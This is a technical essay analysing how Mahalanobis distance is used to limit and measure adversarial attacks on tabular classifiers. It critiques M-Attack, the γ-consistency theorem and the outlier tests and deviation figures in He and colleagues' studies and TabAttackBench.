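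The formula is symmetric in a and b, so it penalizes leaving a rare category as heavily as entering it. A large penalty for entering seems right for an attack that should keep records plausible. But the penalty for leaving is just as large, even though an applicant with a rare occupation who claims a common one will usually produce a more ordinary record.

Features with many categories also get more weight. For two records drawn at random, the average squared distance from one uncorrelated feature with K categories is 2(K − 1), compared with 2 for a numerical feature. A feature with 50 categories, the most that Xu and colleagues allow in their experiments, contributes as much on average as 49 numerical features. If its categories are equally common, changing a record from any one category to another moves it a distance of 10.

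Correlations with other features change the distance. Suppose that half of all applicants are parents and that being a parent has a correlation of 0.6 with age. Changing only the family status, from non-parent to parent, gives a squared distance of 4/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.25. If the age also rises by 1.2 standard deviations, as a regression would predict, the squared distance falls to 4. With the reversed sign from the paper's numerical–categorical formula, the joint change would have a squared distance of 13, more than changing the status alone.

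The mixed distance depends only on δ, so the figure of 6.25 is the same for an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old. It therefore does not single out the 18-year-old parent in Xu and colleagues' example. They argue from the triangle inequality that a record which starts near the data and moves a short distance must stay near it.

### Directions that cost nothing

Because the one-hot columns leave Σ_M without an inverse, Xu and colleagues keep only the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The full squared distance is a sum over eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues s₁, s₂, …:

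δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (v₁ᵀδ)²/s₁ + (v₂ᵀδ)²/s₂ + …

Each eigenvalue s is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Directions in which real records hardly vary therefore have the largest weights, 1/s, and truncation sets those weights to zero. For two standardised numerical features with a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05. If only the first is kept, the change (1, −1), which goes directly against the correlation, has a length of 0 instead of 6.32.

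Truncation can also make a rare category closer than a common one. Suppose a feature is uncorrelated with the others and has three categories with frequencies of 50, 49 and 1 percent. The nonzero eigenvalues of its covariance block are about 0.495 and 0.015. With both eigenvalues kept, the squared distance from the first category is 4.04 to the second and 102 to the third. Dropping the smaller eigenvalue leaves the squared distance to the second at 4.04 but reduces the squared distance to the third to 1.01.

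This is likely in practice because one-hot columns have small variances. A standardised numerical feature has a variance of 1, while no eigenvalue of a one-hot block can exceed 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated, ranking directions by variance therefore discards categorical directions first, starting with those for rare categories. The penalty has no gradient in the discarded directions, so only the L1 limit and the limit on changed categories restrain the attack there. Xu and colleagues do not report m.

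Research on anomaly detection suggests that low-variance directions can hold much of the information that separates unusual data from normal data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used the internal features of an image classifier to separate familiar images from images of another kind. The full Mahalanobis distance scored 93.92 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 88.09 using just the nine directions with the most variance, and 94.05 using the other 503. In medical images, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found that unfamiliar images stood out from normal variation 1.64 times as much in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones.

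*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared many vision models and found that low-variance directions dominate detection in some, while a few high-variance directions are enough in others. *ReMaD* (2026) even recommends discarding small eigenvalues, because these directions may contain irrelevant features of a pretrained model. Discarding them can be sensible for a detector that faces accidental anomalies, but a budget or penalty has to withstand an attacker who looks for directions where large changes add little to the distance. In a table, a direction with almost no variance often reflects a real rule, such as two columns that always agree.

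*Factor Analysis of Mixed Data for Anomaly Detection* (Davidow and Matteson, 2020) provides the closest evidence for mixed tables. On a KDD Cup data set, the first 20 and last 40 directions identified anomalies best, and those in the middle did no better than chance. The method also gives a switch between categories a weight of 1/p(a) + 1/p(b), but it rescales the one-hot columns before computing the directions. A rare category then has a variance close to 1, so dropping the smallest eigenvalues no longer removes rare categories just because they are rare, but it can still remove directions that go against a correlation.

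### Pseudo-inverses and regularisation

A less drastic option is the pseudo-inverse, which drops only the eigenvalues that are exactly zero. *High dimensionality* (2019) traces this version of the Mahalanobis distance to Mardia (1977). It works well for one-hot encoding alone. It ignores the direction that adds the same amount to every column of a feature, but a valid switch never moves in that direction, so the squared distance is still 1/p(a) + 1/p(b). Deleting one column from each one-hot group gives the same distances.

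Zero eigenvalues can have other causes, though. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree, and each is "yes" in half of the records. Under the pseudo-inverse, switching both has a squared distance of 4, while switching only one, which creates a combination found in no real record, has a squared distance of 1. A distance limit can therefore allow the second change and forbid the first. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, define the distance as infinite for any change that leaves the directions in which the data vary. Used as a limit on attacks, their definition would forbid the single switch, but with few records it would also forbid harmless changes that the sample happens not to contain.

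Prekopcsák and Lemire (2010), in *Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures*, classified time series by their nearest neighbours. Error rates with the pseudo-inverse were on average twice as high as with shrinkage or a matrix containing only variances. This was a hard test for the pseudo-inverse because a time series often has more values than there are training examples.

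Regularisation keeps every direction but changes the weights. A ridge adds a constant α to each eigenvalue s, so the weight becomes 1/(s + α). Zozoulenko and colleagues use Tikhonov regularisation, with a weight of s/(s + α)², which approaches zero as the variance does. Shrinkage mixes the covariance matrix with its own diagonal. The table compares the squared distances of three changes: a switch between two categories with frequencies of 50 percent each, a switch between categories with frequencies of 99 and 1 percent, and the change (1, −1) in two identical standardised columns.

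| Treatment of Σ | 50/50 switch | 99/1 switch | Separating identical columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 4 | 101 | infinite |
| Discard eigenvalues below 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 4 | 101 | 0 |
| Ridge, α = 0.1 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Tikhonov, α = 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, weight 0.1 on the diagonal | 4.2 | 106 | 20 |

Of these treatments, only shrinkage both keeps the distance large for changes to rare categories and gives a finite, positive distance to changes that make identical columns differ. A ridge adds the same amount to every column's variance, which swamps the small variance of a rare category. Shrinkage adds an amount proportional to each column's variance, so it is the better choice for tables that mix numerical and one-hot columns.

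### The experiments

Xu and colleagues test M-Attack on three public data sets. They remove categorical features with more than 50 categories.

| Data set | Prediction | Numerical features | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | whether an online transaction is fraudulent | 108 | 32 |
| Home Credit | whether a borrower will repay a loan | 73 | 28 |
| Criteo | whether a user will click on an advertisement | 13 | 7 |

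Xu and colleagues first test whether the penalty keeps attacked records near the data. They estimate the probability density of the clean training records with kernel density estimation, so a record's likelihood depends on how close it is to those records. They then compare clean test records with records attacked at λ = 0 (no penalty) and λ = 6. At λ = 0, the attacked records have clearly lower likelihoods than the clean ones. At λ = 6, most attacked records have high likelihoods, as most clean records do.

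The result supports the penalty but doesn't show that using covariances helps. Any penalty on the size of δ keeps a record closer to the original, and a record that barely changes keeps most of its likelihood. A comparison with a plain L2 penalty, at the same rate of successful attacks, would have shown whether the covariances contribute anything beyond limiting the size of the change.

The value λ = 6 is also very strict if the full distance applies. Even the category switch with the smallest penalty would have to raise the loss by 6 × 4 = 24. For the usual cross-entropy loss, that means reducing the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to about 4 in 100 billion. With λ = 6, M-Attack must therefore either leave most categories alone or change them mainly in directions where truncation has made the penalty small. The likelihood plots do not show which of these happens.

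In a second experiment, a detector rejects any record whose likelihood is below the 10th percentile of clean records. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier labels the original record correctly and the attacked one incorrectly, and the detector accepts the attacked record. This is a better measure than the error rate alone, because an attacker gains nothing from a record that the bank refuses to process. The detector is still a lenient test of plausibility, since a record at the 11th percentile passes.

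The two competing attacks change the numerical features first and the categories second. One tries every combination of the most influential categorical features, and the other changes them one at a time. M-Attack succeeds more often than either on IEEE-CIS and Criteo, but all three have high success rates on Home Credit. The one-at-a-time attack is the fastest, but M-Attack's running time does not grow with the number of categories it may change.

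Xu and colleagues also add the distance penalty to the competing attacks and vary λ, using 100 random test records for each setting. At similar average distances, M-Attack always reaches the highest average loss, and its lead is largest when the distance is small. This supports changing numerical and categorical features together, since a numerical change can reduce the distance that a categorical switch adds, as in the example of age and family status. But every attack uses the same distance measure, so the result doesn't show whether a small mixed distance makes a record realistic.

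All the results come from one small neural network with two layers and 64 hidden units. Xu and colleagues leave tree-based classifiers to future work, and M-Attack could not use them directly because they provide no gradient. The paper presents its results almost entirely as plots, so the exact sizes of the differences are hard to determine.

### Gower distance and later attacks

Gower distance, which dates from 1971, is a simpler way to compare mixed records. It divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, scores each categorical feature 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ, and then sums or averages the results. Switching category therefore adds as much distance as moving a numerical feature across its entire range, whether the new category is common or rare.

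This gives categories a large influence. Van de Velden and colleagues calculate that two random records differ on average by 0.19 in a normally distributed feature and 0.33 in a uniformly distributed one, but by 0.5 in a feature with two equally common categories and 0.8 in one with five. To remove the imbalance, they divide each feature's distance by its average.

When Gower distance is used to limit changes to a record, every change adds to the distance, and there is no matrix to invert. But it ignores correlations, as the L-p norms do, and treats all pairs of categories alike. *Learning Unified Distance Metric for Heterogeneous Attribute Data Clustering* (2026) criticises one-hot encoding for treating pairs alike. The mixed Mahalanobis distance distinguishes between pairs by the categories' frequency, not their meaning. If "nurse", "doctor" and "sailor" were equally common and uncorrelated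 with other features, every switch among them would have a squared distance of 6.

More recent attacks on mixed records use other methods. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counts 19 gradient-based methods and 23 that need no gradient. Some of the gradient-based methods keep one-hot groups consistent during the search or project the attacked record back to a valid one afterwards. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts each category into a floating-point value so that one gradient-based perturbation can cover every feature. It is a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger in a model during training, so it is only loosely related to M-Attack.

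The nearest successor is the attack in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025). They object that changing a one-hot category moves a record a large, fixed L2 distance, while a much smaller numerical change can often fool the classifier. Their attack replaces the covariance matrix with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. It perturbs the compressed version, which combines both kinds of feature, and decodes the result into a record with one definite category per categorical feature. Across six data sets and three types of classifier, it produced far fewer outliers than standard gradient attacks on the original features, although its success depended heavily on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the data.

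## Distance from the original record and distance from the data

The record-to-record distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), measures how far an attack moves a record. Statistical plausibility depends on where the record ends up, and the record-to-centre distance, √((x' − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x' − μ)), is a closer measure of that because μ is the mean of the data. A Mahalanobis budget limits only the record-to-record distance. To justify the penalty in M-Attack, Xu and colleagues argue that limiting this distance is enough to keep the attacked record near the data.

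### The argument from the triangle inequality

Their argument has three premises.

1. The original record is an ordinary one, so its distance r from the centre is small.
2. Distances obey the triangle inequality: going straight from the centre to the attacked record is never longer than going by way of the original. With a budget of ε, the attacked record is therefore at most r + ε from the centre.
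3. A small distance from the centre means a high density. This is true of Gaussian data, which Xu and colleagues assume here, because the log density is a constant minus half the squared distance.

It follows that an attack with a small enough budget produces a probable record.

As written, Xu and colleagues' proof has a gap, because it uses squared distances, which don't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a single standardised feature has a mean of 0, and an attack moves a record from 1 to 2. The squared distance is 1 from the mean to the original record and 1 from the original to the attacked record, but 4 from the mean to the attacked record, which is more than the other two combined.

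Taking square roots repairs the proof, but the squared values are easy to misread. If the original has a squared distance of 100 from the centre and the attack adds a step with a squared length of 0.01, the squared distance can grow to (10 + 0.1)² = 102.01, rather than the 100.01 obtained by adding the squared values. That increase of 2.01 is about 200 times the squared length of the step, and it would cut a Gaussian density by 63 percent.

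### How much room an ordinary record has

An ordinary record's distance from the centre grows with the number of features. If Σ has an inverse, the average squared distance equals the number of features, whatever the shape of the data. With 100 features, a typical record is therefore about 10 from the centre.

If the 100 features are Gaussian, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, and 5 percent of records are more than √124.3 = 11.15 from the centre. Researchers often use this value as a cut-off for outliers. A typical record is about 10 from the centre, so a step of about 1.15 straight outward takes it to the cut-off.

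Most directions are safer. After a step of Mahalanobis length m, the new distance r' from the centre satisfies

r'² = r² + 2rm cos θ + m²

where θ is the angle, in whitened coordinates, between the step and the outward direction. With 100 features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the outward one: cos θ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. At exactly a right angle the record can move √(124.3 − 100) = 4.9 before it reaches the cut-off.

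| Gaussian features | Typical distance from centre | 5% cut-off | Outward step to reach it | Step at a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.28 | 1.12 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 11.15 | 1.15 | 4.93 |
| 1,000 | 31.62 | 32.78 | 1.16 | 8.64 |

The budget can't be much larger than 1, regardless of the number of features, if it is to guarantee that a typical record stays inside the cut-off. Even a budget that small gives no guarantee for records that start near the cut-off, or for the 5 percent that start beyond it.

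An attacker has no particular reason to move outward, though. Take the strongest step against a linear classifier, δ* = εΣg/√(gᵀΣg). Let s be the original record's score in standard deviations from the average score, with the sign chosen so that the attack raises it. The formula then becomes

r'² = r² + 2εs + ε²

A correctly classified record usually has a negative s if the decision threshold is near the average score. If s = −1, a step of 1 brings the record to the average score and closer to the centre. A step of 2 leaves its distance from the centre unchanged, and only longer steps increase it. The worst case in the triangle inequality is therefore a poor estimate of the record's distance from the centre after this attack. It is a better estimate when the threshold is far from the average score, as in fraud detection, and the attack tries to make an ordinary transaction look fraudulent.

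A record can also be unrealistic because it is too close to the mean, and an upper limit on distance never rejects such a record. With 100 Gaussian features, the density is highest at the mean, but fewer than one record in 1,000 lies within a Mahalanobis distance of 7.8 from it. An applicant who is exactly average on all 100 features would be very strange, because real applicants differ from the average somewhere.

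### An outlier test on the wrong distance

The two distances are easy to confuse. He and colleagues introduce Mahalanobis distance as a measure of how far an attack deviates from the data distribution, but their formula measures the attacked record's distance from the original record, not from the mean. In *TabAttackBench*, a comparison of five attacks on eleven data sets, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) give the same formula and add an outlier test. They count an attacked record as an outlier if its distance exceeds the square root of the chi-squared value, and explain that such a point is farther than expected from the centre of the distribution. That would be right if the formula measured distance from the centre.

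When the test is applied to the distance between two records, it can accept unrealistic records and reject real ones. With 100 Gaussian features, a record that starts 10 from the centre and moves 11 straight outward ends up 21 from the centre, farther out than practically any real record. It still passes, because 11 is below the limit of 11.15. If the attacker instead submits another genuine application, chosen at random, the test would call it an outlier 99.9 percent of the time, because the squared distance between two random records averages 200 and the squared limit is about 124.

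The later attack by He and colleagues, which perturbs records in compressed form, does use the distance from the centre. But the test printed in the paper compares the unsquared distance with a chi-squared value, which is a threshold for the squared distance. For a compressed record with 16 dimensions, this makes the cut-off 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the code follows the printed formula, the test misses all but the most extreme outliers, which would affect the outlier rates the paper reports.

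### Data with gaps and long tails

Distance no longer indicates density when the data have more than one centre. Suppose a feature has two equally common clusters, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 3² + 0.3² = 9.09, so the overall standard deviation is 3.01.

A record at −3 has a distance of about 1 from the centre. A budget of 1 allows an attacker to move it to 0, where that distance is zero. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data has a density 1.6 times as high at 0 as at −3. In the real data, 0 is ten within-cluster standard deviations from the centre of either cluster, and the density there is about 4 × 10⁻²² of the density at −3. Neither the distance between the original and altered records nor the distance from the centre reflects this drop in density.

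Only a drastic reduction in the budget helps. A budget of 0.2 still allows the record to move by 0.6, which is two of its cluster's standard deviations. A budget of 2 is enough to reach the middle of the other cluster, where the record is ordinary again, so in data like these a longer move can be more plausible than a shorter one.

One-hot columns are an extreme case because they contain only zeros and ones. For a feature with two equally common categories, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), which no record can have. M-Attack avoids such values by drawing one category at the end, but requiring a small distance from the centre wouldn't have ruled them out.

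Compressing the records first may not solve the problem. He and colleagues train an autoencoder with a loss term that pulls the compressed records towards a standard Gaussian, which has a single centre. But its weight is only between 0.0001 and 0.01, and another term trains the model to separate the classes. A plot of compressed records from a phishing data set shows distinct clusters for legitimate and malicious websites. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary could leave a record between two such clusters, where a Mahalanobis distance based on a single mean and covariance matrix would make it look normal.

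Skewed features cause a milder error. Amounts of money and waiting times often pile up near zero and have a long upper tail. The exponential distribution is a simple model of this shape, and its standard deviation equals its mean. About 8 percent of values are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but a value 1.5 standard deviations below it would be negative, which is impossible. Both points have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the mean. Taking logarithms can reduce the skew, but gaps between clusters require local density estimates or learned models.

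### The γ-consistency theorem

Erdemir and colleagues try to prove that a Mahalanobis budget keeps attacked records realistic. They adapt the consistency condition of Mathov and colleagues: an attacked record is γ-consistent if its density is at least γ under a Gaussian with a mean of zero and the covariance matrix Σ_y of class y. Their theorem states that, under a Mahalanobis budget of ε,

0 < √(2C − 2 log γ) ≤ ε

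where C is the logarithm of the Gaussian's highest density. They conclude that attacked records become more consistent as the Mahalanobis length of δ shrinks.

In the supplementary material, Erdemir and colleagues prove this by writing the log density of the attacked record as

log γ = C − ½ δᵀΣ_y⁻¹δ

But this formula is the log density of the perturbation. The log density of the attacked record has x + δ where the formula has δ, and the two agree for every perturbation only if x = 0, that is, if the original record is exactly average. Rearranging the formula also shows that √(2C − 2 log γ) is the Mahalanobis length of δ, so the theorem only restates its assumption that the perturbation is within the budget.

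The error is large when there are many features. With a budget of 1, the formula puts the density of every attacked record at no less than 61 percent of the maximum. With 100 features, a typical real record is at a Mahalanobis distance of 10 from the centre, and its density is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², times the maximum. Attacked records would therefore appear far more consistent than the real records they came from.

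A correct version is easy to derive from the triangle inequality. If the original is at distance r from the centre, then

log f(x + δ) ≥ C − ½(r + ε)²

where f is the Gaussian density. Compared with the original, the log density falls by at most rε + ε²/2. For r = 10 and ε = 1 that is 10.5, so the density could fall by a factor of about 36,000. A step of the same length at a right angle to the outward direction reduces it by a factor of only 1.6. A smaller budget does give a better guarantee, as Erdemir and colleagues wanted to show, but with many features the guarantee is weak.

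Using a mean of zero is also a problem, because standardising the features gives the whole data set a mean of zero, but the individual classes generally have other means. If the class means are 2 apart and 30 percent of borrowers are bad, the good borrowers' mean is 0.6 from the overall mean, and a density for good borrowers should be centred there.

Erdemir and colleagues also offer experimental support, using a neural network that detects spammers on Twitter. For 1,660 attacked records, they compute the squared Mahalanobis length of each perturbation, using the covariance matrix of legitimate users. The average is 2.1 for perturbations with a plain L2 limit and 1.28 for those with a Mahalanobis limit based on the same matrix. They take the lower average as evidence that perturbations with the Mahalanobis limit are more realistic. But that limit directly restricts the length being measured,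 so the lower average shows mainly that the restriction was effective.

The average squared Mahalanobis length can fall even if no perturbation changes direction. Suppose a step of Euclidean length 1 has a Mahalanobis length of 1 for half the records and 3 for the other half. The average squared Mahalanobis length is then 5. If every step is rescaled to a Mahalanobis length of 1.5, the Euclidean lengths become 1.5 and 0.5, which still average 1, but the average squared Mahalanobis length falls to 2.25.

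Erdemir and colleagues also plot the records with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the plot, the records attacked under the Mahalanobis limit are closer to those of legitimate users. This is more relevant because the plot shows the attacked records rather than the perturbations, but it doesn't quantify the difference, and UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. Xu and colleagues' density estimates for M-Attack are stronger evidence because they measure the attacked records without reusing the distance that the attack penalised.

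### Which records to compare with

A record's plausibility depends on which group of records it is supposed to resemble. Xu and colleagues use all clean records, while Mathov and colleagues use the original record's class. Erdemir and colleagues compare attacked records with the attacker's target class, reasoning that a successful attack makes a record look benign.

These choices can give opposite answers. Suppose good borrowers average 0 on some feature and bad borrowers average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and 30 percent of borrowers are bad. An attack moves a typical bad borrower's record from 2 to 0.

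| Comparison group | Distance from centre before | Distance from centre after |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Bad borrowers (original class) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Good borrowers (target class) | 2.00 | 0 |

The record becomes more ordinary among all borrowers and among good ones, and less ordinary among bad ones.

The original class hardly matters for evading detection. A bank doesn't know whether a new applicant is a good or a bad borrower, so its anomaly detector can only compare the record with all borrowers or with the class that the classifier predicts. The attacked record passes easily in both cases. The original class does matter for testing whether the classifier would fail on records that real bad borrowers have. An attack provides little evidence about these failures if the record it produces no longer resembles theirs.

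### When the new prediction is correct

If an attack makes a bad borrower's record look like a good borrower's, the classifier may be right to change its answer. In the example above, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an honest applicant with a value of 0 is a bad borrower:

0.3 × e⁻² / (0.3 × e⁻² + 0.7) ≈ 0.05

So 95 percent of such applicants are good borrowers, and a classifier that approves them is doing its job.

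The condition set by Mathov and colleagues uses the original class but doesn't exclude this possibility. It requires the record to be probable given the class, P(x' | y), whereas the objection concerns the probability of the class given the record, P(y | x'). At a value of 1, halfway between the two means, the density among bad borrowers is still 61 percent of its maximum, but only 30 percent of applicants with that value are bad borrowers.

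*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found that only 6 of 53 studies considered whether an attack preserves the true class. The review gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a rejection would be justified. The review also notes that preserving correlations helps make a record plausible but does not ensure that its class stays the same.

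Choosing a better distance can't fully solve this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a distance as aligned with the true classes if every record is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new record without error by finding the nearest example.

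The Mahalanobis distance isn't aligned in this sense. If the true boundary between good and bad borrowers is at 1 on some feature, a good record at 0.9 is closer to a bad one at 1.1 than to a good one at 0. Rescaling the feature by its standard deviation doesn't change that. Computing the covariance matrix from all borrowers makes the problem slightly worse, because pooling the classes shortens the distance between their means. The pooled budget therefore allows larger changes in the directions that are likely to change the true class.

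Tramèr and colleagues also show that a classifier that resists every change within a budget can be wrong when such a change alters the correct answer. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 percent of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. They then altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The classifier's answer matched people's for 60 percent of the images altered by an algorithm, but only 12 percent of those the researchers altered by hand. A loan classifier with the same fault would keep rejecting applicants whose finances had really improved.

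The best answer to the objection is that an attacker may not care about the true class. The review reports that Kireev and colleagues argue that a threat is real whenever the adversary reaches the goal with a feasible record, even if the true class changes. This seems right for an adversary whose gain depends only on the classifier's decision. But if the true class has changed, the decision may still be correct, and a robustness measure that counts every such decision as an error will exaggerate the classifier's faults.

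Whether the true class changes depends on what caused the record to change. An unemployed applicant who falsely claims to have a job is as likely to default as before, so approving the loan is a mistake even if most people with that record repay. An applicant who actually finds a job may deserve the loan. The clearest case of an unchanged class is malware, which remains malicious when its author adds harmless content. A distance between feature values cannot distinguish a false claim from a real improvement, because the two can produce identical records.

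Research on counterfactual explanations, which tell rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted, illustrates this. According to Mathov and colleagues, Kanamori and colleagues used an approximation of the Mahalanobis distance, together with a measure of local outliers, to find realistic changes. The goal of such changes can be a real improvement in the applicant's position.

### The case for using the distance anyway

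A Mahalanobis budget can be useful even though it doesn't guarantee realistic records. It has a clear advantage over the L-p norms when the data are roughly elliptical, meaning that the density falls from a single centre and its contours are ellipsoids with the shape of Σ. A distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian can also satisfy this condition, although the chi-squared cut-off would no longer exclude exactly 5 percent of records.

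A Mahalanobis limit can keep altered records much closer to the data than an L2 limit does. For example, two standardised Gaussian features might have a correlation of 0.95, with the original record at the centre. An L2 budget of 1 then lets an attacker move the record against the correlation to a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47 from the centre. Only one real record in 22,000 is at least that far out. A Mahalanobis budget of 1.79 covers the same area, so it gives the attacker as much freedom overall, but it keeps every altered record within 1.79 of the centre. One real record in five is at least that far out.

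The distance also takes little computation. A researcher computes Σ⁻¹ once, and with 100 features each evaluation then takes about 10,000 multiplications, however many records the data set has. By contrast, a kernel density estimate in its basic form compares the attacked record with every stored record. The squared distance also has a simple gradient, 2Σ⁻¹δ, so it is easy to add to an attack's objective as a penalty.

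An attack could also directly limit the changed record's distance from the centre, with little extra computation. The gradient of the squared distance is 2Σ⁻¹(x' − μ), and after whitening both limits are ordinary balls, one around the original record and one around the mean. With 100 features and a limit of 11.15 on the distance from the centre, the earlier move from 10 to 21 would be impossible, but the move from −3 into the gap between the two clusters would still satisfy both limits.

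## Measuring how far attacked records drift from the data

A researcher can also run attacks unchanged and compute Mahalanobis distances afterwards to compare how far they push records from real data. This doesn't limit the attacker, and it works for attacks that don't use a covariance matrix. The 2024 study of imperceptibility by He and colleagues used this approach, and they applied it again on a larger scale in TabAttackBench.

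### Five attacks in the 2024 study

Two of the five attacks can change each feature by at most 0.3, a fixed L-infinity budget. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of that size along the sign of the gradient, and PGD takes several smaller steps. The other three have no fixed limit and search for a small change that causes a misclassification. DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the length of the perturbation plus a term that shrinks as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. LowProFool, by Ballet and colleagues, concentrates its changes on features that correlate weakly with the label.

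The study attacked a logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network, each trained on five data sets: Adult (census records, for predicting income), German Credit, COMPAS, Diabetes and Breast Cancer. LowProFool ran only on the last two because it can't handle categorical features. The study excluded the Carlini–Wagner attack on the support vector classifier, where it succeeded less than 30 percent of the time on every data set.

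He et al. call the average Mahalanobis distance between the attacked and original records "deviation". On logistic regression and the neural network, Carlini–Wagner had the lowest deviation in nine of ten cases. The exception was logistic regression on German Credit, where FGSM and PGD had slightly lower deviation. On the support vector classifier, DeepFool had the lowest deviation on all five data sets. LowProFool had higher deviation than Carlini–Wagner in all four comparisons and higher than DeepFool in five of six, even though it is the only one of the five attacks designed for tabular data.

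The comparison is unfair to FGSM and PGD because they use their whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would be enough. On Diabetes with logistic regression, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner both succeeded 75 percent of the time, but FGSM's perturbations had four times the Euclidean length. A smaller budget might have fooled the classifier just as often, so the high deviation of FGSM and PGD is partly a result of setting the budget at 0.3.

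The averages also include failed attacks, which could lower the average for an attack that often stops early. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on only 45 percent of Adult records against the neural network, compared with 85 percent for FGSM. Its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.187. Even if every failure had left the record unchanged, the successful perturbations would have averaged 0.187/0.452 = 0.41, still less than FGSM's 0.57, so failures don't explain the whole difference here.

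Even the attack with the lowest deviation can change an individual record a lot. One patient in the Diabetes data had a glucose level of 86 and a body mass index of 30.2. To make logistic regression predict diabetes, Carlini–Wagner raised these to 136 and 43.2, which is severe obesity. DeepFool raised them to 160 and 49, and LowProFool to 199 and 67.1. A patient with such values may well have diabetes, in which case the new prediction would be right.

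### Deviations that are too small

The deviations in the 2024 study can't be Mahalanobis distances, because many are smaller than the study's other measurements allow. A perturbation's Mahalanobis length is at least |δᵢ|/σᵢ for every feature i, so it is also at least the average of these ratios. He and colleagues report the sum of the ratios as "sensitivity", so dividing sensitivity by the number of numerical features gives a lower limit on the Mahalanobis length, whatever units the features have.

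The results for logistic regression on Diabetes, which has eight features, break this limit for every attack.

| Attack | Success | Euclidean length | Reported deviation | Lowest possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.0% | 0.784 | 0.138 | 0.211 |
| PGD | 75.0% | 0.784 | 0.138 | 0.211 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75.0% | 0.194 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 0.272 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 0.755 | 0.137 | 0.169 |

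FGSM's deviation for logistic regression is also too small on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. On Adult, it is 0.079 but should be at least 0.62.

The true gap is probably wider. If the features run from 0 to 1, as the budget of 0.3 suggests, no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, so changing a feature by 0.3 adds at least 0.6 to the sensitivity. FGSM changed 7.4 features per record on average, so its sensitivity should be above 4, but the reported value is 1.69. That value looks like an average over the features instead of a sum. If so, the lower limit is 1.69 itself, twelve times the reported deviation.

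The most likely cause is that the code multiplied by the covariance matrix instead of its inverse. The result would then be the Euclidean length of the change times the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For FGSM on Diabetes, the deviation divided by the Euclidean length is 0.175, a typical standard deviation for a feature that runs from 0 to 1. This is an inference from the published numbers, not the code.

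Leaving out the inversion of the covariance matrix would change which changes count as large, as well as the scale. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, the change (1, 1) would have a length of 1.97 instead of 1.01, and the change (1, −1) would have a length of 0.32 instead of 6.32. Attacks would therefore score better by going against the correlations in the data.

The ranking of the attacks partly holds, because it also appears in the Euclidean lengths of the perturbations. Carlini–Wagner has the shortest perturbations in the same nine of ten cases, and LowProFool's are longer than DeepFool's in the same five of six. The study therefore shows which attacks make small changes, but it provides little evidence about which attacks follow the data's correlations.

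### Outlier rates in TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench replaces the average deviation with an outlier rate, the share of attacked records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a cut-off. It drops LowProFool and adds BIM, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, and random Gaussian noise as a baseline. The classifiers are logistic regression, a plain neural network, and two transformers for tabular data, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three of the eleven data sets contain categorical features, and numerical features are scaled from 0 to 1.

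On Adult, He and colleagues report outlier rates near 100 percent for FGSM, BIM and PGD, 14 to 34 percent for Carlini–Wagner, and 20 to 46 percent for DeepFool. On Electricity, the rates are 60 to 88 percent for the first three attacks, 2 to 9 percent for Carlini–Wagner, and 12 to 39 percent for DeepFool.

Outlier rates vary more across the eight numerical data sets. On Higgs, a physics data set, FGSM, BIM and PGD mostly reach 100 percent, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool stay between 12 and 25 percent. On Breast Cancer, even Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool produce 67 to 93 percent outliers. On phoneme, a small speech data set, BIM produces only 11 percent against TabTransformer.

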